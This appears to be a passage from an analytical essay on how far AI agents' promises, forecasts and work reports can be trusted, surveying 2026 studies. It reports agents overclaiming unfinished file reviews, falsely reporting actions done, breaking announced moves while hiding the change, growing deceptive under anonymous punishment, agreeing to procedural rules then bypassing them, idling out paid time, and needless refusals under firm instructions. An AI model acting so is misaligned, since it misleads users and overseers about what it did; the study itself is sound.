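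An agent that overestimates how long a task will take meets most of its deadlines, but the buyer has to wait or plan around a later date than necessary. Sol's forecasts were on average about three times the actual time, regardless of task length, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error.

However, a buyer can't lower every agent's predictions by the same amount. In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs and then guess what percentage score their work would get. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently guessed too high, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low. Subtracting 20 points from both agents' guesses would make Opus 5's less accurate.

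### When an agent's confidence becomes useful

In some kinds of work, agents judge their results well once they have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. At the end, the agents were more confident in a successful attempt than in a failed one about 85% of the time. That rate was no more than 60% halfway through the task and still below 70% when the task was 90% complete.

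Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one, and the average run had more than eight. When an agent drops a line of search, its earlier confidence in that line has little bearing on its final answer.

The coding agents' reviews were barely informative even after the work was done. This may be because a coding agent can't see the hidden tests used to judge its code, whereas a research agent that finds a page matching every clue has good evidence that its answer is right.

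A confidence estimate made late in a task is less useful to a buyer, who usually has to spend money before the work is finished, than to the agent's own company, which can check a doubtful result before delivering it. Li and colleagues found that restarting the task when final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through.

Training can improve early estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding and was rewarded for accuracy using a Brier-type score. It was also rewarded for completing the task, which removed the incentive to fail on purpose to make its estimates accurate. The average gap between estimated and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the agent completed tasks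 about as often as before.

After training, the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

### Promises an agent has no way of keeping

A supplier that can't estimate its odds might still promise to check the port on Wednesday morning and report by noon. But an agent that runs only when somebody writes to it can't keep even that promise. Tang and colleagues call such promises empty commitments and point out that they fail Searle's condition that the speaker must be able to do what is promised.

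A promise can be empty for three reasons. The agent may lack the tool, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" but can't send email. It may not be running at the right time, as with "I'll remind you tomorrow". Or the promise may depend on someone the agent can't instruct, as with "A colleague will call you back".

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises. In these requests, users ask the agent to remind them of something, watch for an event, arrange a call, deliver something later, or remember a fact for next time. Just over half came from templates, because real chat logs contained almost no requests of this kind.

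The researchers tried the requests in five setups. In one, the agent had no tools, and in another it had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added a scheduler, a long-term memory or a way to open tickets for human staff. Models could see their tools, but in the main version they weren't told whether they would run again.

Without tools, the four small open-weight models failed 45.9% of the time, making empty promises in 37.2% of cases and falsely reporting that the task was already done in 8.7%. The failure rate fell to 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with tickets and 14.8% with a scheduler. An agent with the right tool can still fail by promising a reminder and never setting it.

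GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was only 4.4%, mostly because it replied that it couldn't do what the user asked. It never falsely reported an action as done in 5,860 responses across all the setups. However, GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every model's replies, including its own. Human reviewers thought it judged some of the small models' replies too harshly. Even if every such disagreement counts in those models' favour, they failed at least 31.5% of the time.

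Tang and colleagues then tested three fixes on the small models. The first was to tell the models plainly when they would run and what they could remember. The second was to instruct them firmly to call the right tool immediately or say no. The third was to run an automatic checker on each reply and have the model rewrite any that failed. A refusal is needless if the agent could have done what it declined to do.

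| | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | up 1.9 points |
| Give firm instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | up 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | up 0.8 points |

Stating the facts requires almost nothing extra and helps when the agent can't do what the user wants, but it doesn't get the agent to use a scheduler it already has. Firm instructions made some models refuse to set reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies worked best, but the same checker flagged the bad replies and scored the new ones, which probably makes the method look better than it is. When the agent had a memory tool, this method raised needless refusals by 5 points. Rewriting makes a reply honest but doesn't set the reminder, so the user still has to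 set it.

A percentage would help in very few of these cases. If the agent has no scheduler, the chance of a reminder is zero, and it should say, "I can't do that, but you could set an alarm on your phone." If it has a scheduler, it should set the reminder before promising anything. Likewise, the supplier's agent should schedule its Wednesday check before telling the buyer to expect a report. A percentage is useful only after that, for remaining risks such as the port's website being down.

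### Promises an agent could have kept

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether nine models do what they announced when nothing prevents it, using six games with three to five players. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and can put any of them into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If a player in a group of three announces a contribution of 5 but keeps the tokens, that player gains 2.5 compared with contributing them, and each of the others loses 2.5.

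In 56.6% of scenarios, the models did not make the move they had announced. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57% and GPT-5 at 64%.

The researchers assigned the announcements, so these figures do not measure how often models break their own promises. Each model read that it had "publicly announced" a move, read what the others had announced, and then chose what to do. The researchers instructed it to maximise its payout, and it would never meet the other players again.

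Shi and colleagues argue that models that abandon an assigned commitment would probably abandon their own too. This may not follow, because people in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises much more often than they honoured a promise somebody else had made to the same person. Shi and colleagues' test more closely resembles a case where one run of an agent accepts an order and another run, with no memory of the conversation, has to fulfil it.

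Many of the departures were also harmless. When a model could gain without hurting the group, it departed from its announced action 73% of the time, compared with 38% when its gain came at the group's expense. Some departures helped the others, as when a model announced a catch that would have destroyed a shared fishery and then took fewer fish.

More worryingly, most models usually gave reasons that did not acknowledge any change from the announced move. A company that searched its agents' explanations for signs of bad faith would miss most of these cases, so it would do better to compare the announcements with the moves.

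Models in another experiment made their own promises and broke far fewer. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues had groups of five play a similar game for 20 rounds in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026). Qwen Plus made 143 promises to contribute a specific number of tokens and broke 13.3% of them, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Most of the models became more deceptive when punishment became anonymous.

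Both experiments used old models, and newer ones may behave differently. But the 2026 models in Sajja and colleagues' catering experiment also broke many contracts when told only to maximise their own gains.

Agents can also break promises about how they will work. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave six models instructions about procedure, such as opening files one at a time. Under the default wording, none of them complied. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and then bypassed it in all ten runs. Compliance was 97% for tasks such as keeping an audit trail, but at most 4% for reading files or masking private data. Removing the tools that let models hand work to other agents raised compliance from 0% to 75%. A supplier could similarly remove its agent's ability to reassign the truck.

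Agents sometimes break a promise because they forget it. Tang and colleagues cite two recent tests, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, and report that agents fail to act on an intention when the time comes. In both tests, the agent is still running at that time, so it could have kept its promise, unlike a chatbot that promises a reminder and then stops running.

### Claims about finished work

Agents often overstate the work they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's memory limit. The researchers checked the logs and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

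Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either described the review as complete or didn't mention the unread files. The table shows five of the models.

| | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
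| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 80% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the problems the researchers had planted, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%. Agents covered more files when they had to share the work with helper agents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete had misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the results probably overstate how often agents mislead people about easier work.

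Overclaiming also undermines calibration when probabilities are based on agents' own reports. Agents admitted to an incomplete review in about 13% of all runs, so a company that took their reports at face value would record the other 87% as complete. In fact, agents completed the review in only 32% of runs. An agent that relied on the company's records would tell customers it had an 87% chance of completing a review, which would be far too high.

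An agent that appears to keep a promise of effort may not be doing the work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra stopped within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. But when they read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on practical tasks, they found that it was still making progress near the end in only 11. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful, and in the other 14 it had apparently finished and was sleeping until the time was up. A customer who paid for an hour of effort would need the log to know which of these had happened.

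### Which failures a probability can remedy

Suppose the supplier's agent takes 100 orders from buyers that each have a threshold of 0.7. Twenty come from places the company's trucks don't serve, so delivery is impossible. The agent later drops 8 of the other 80 for better-paying customers. It sends out the remaining 72, but storms and breakdowns stop one in ten, so about 65 orders arrive.

| What the supplier does | What buyers hear | Average result for buyers |
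|---|---|---|
| Promises delivery to everyone | "It will arrive" | 24.8 |
| Quotes its overall record | "65%" | 30.0 |
| Refuses the impossible orders | "We can't" to 20 buyers, "81%" to 80 | 38.8 |
| Also stops the agent from dropping orders | "We can't" to 20 buyers, "90%" to 80 | 46.0 |

Quoting the agent's overall record of "65%" gains buyers 5.2 on average, because it leads them all to use their backups. The figure is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show that some orders are hopeless and that the agent chooses to drop others. Refusing the hopeless orders adds another 8.8, and preventing the agent from dropping orders adds 7.2.

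A calibrated probability therefore helps when an agent misjudges its chances, which in this example means the one order in ten that storms and breakdowns stop. If the agent can't do what it would be promising, it needs to refuse or be given a new tool. If it could keep a promise but doesn't, it needs an instruction, a reminder or a block on the alternative action, because a percentage can help the buyer anticipate broken promises but doesn't give the agent a reason to keep them.

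Even when the problem is that the agent misjudges its chances, its own opinion is a poor source for the probability. The supplier would do better to start from its delivery records for similar orders, with someone other than the agent confirming which ones arrived. It could then use the agent's confidence to adjust that figure, to the extent that this confidence has helped predict past deliveries.
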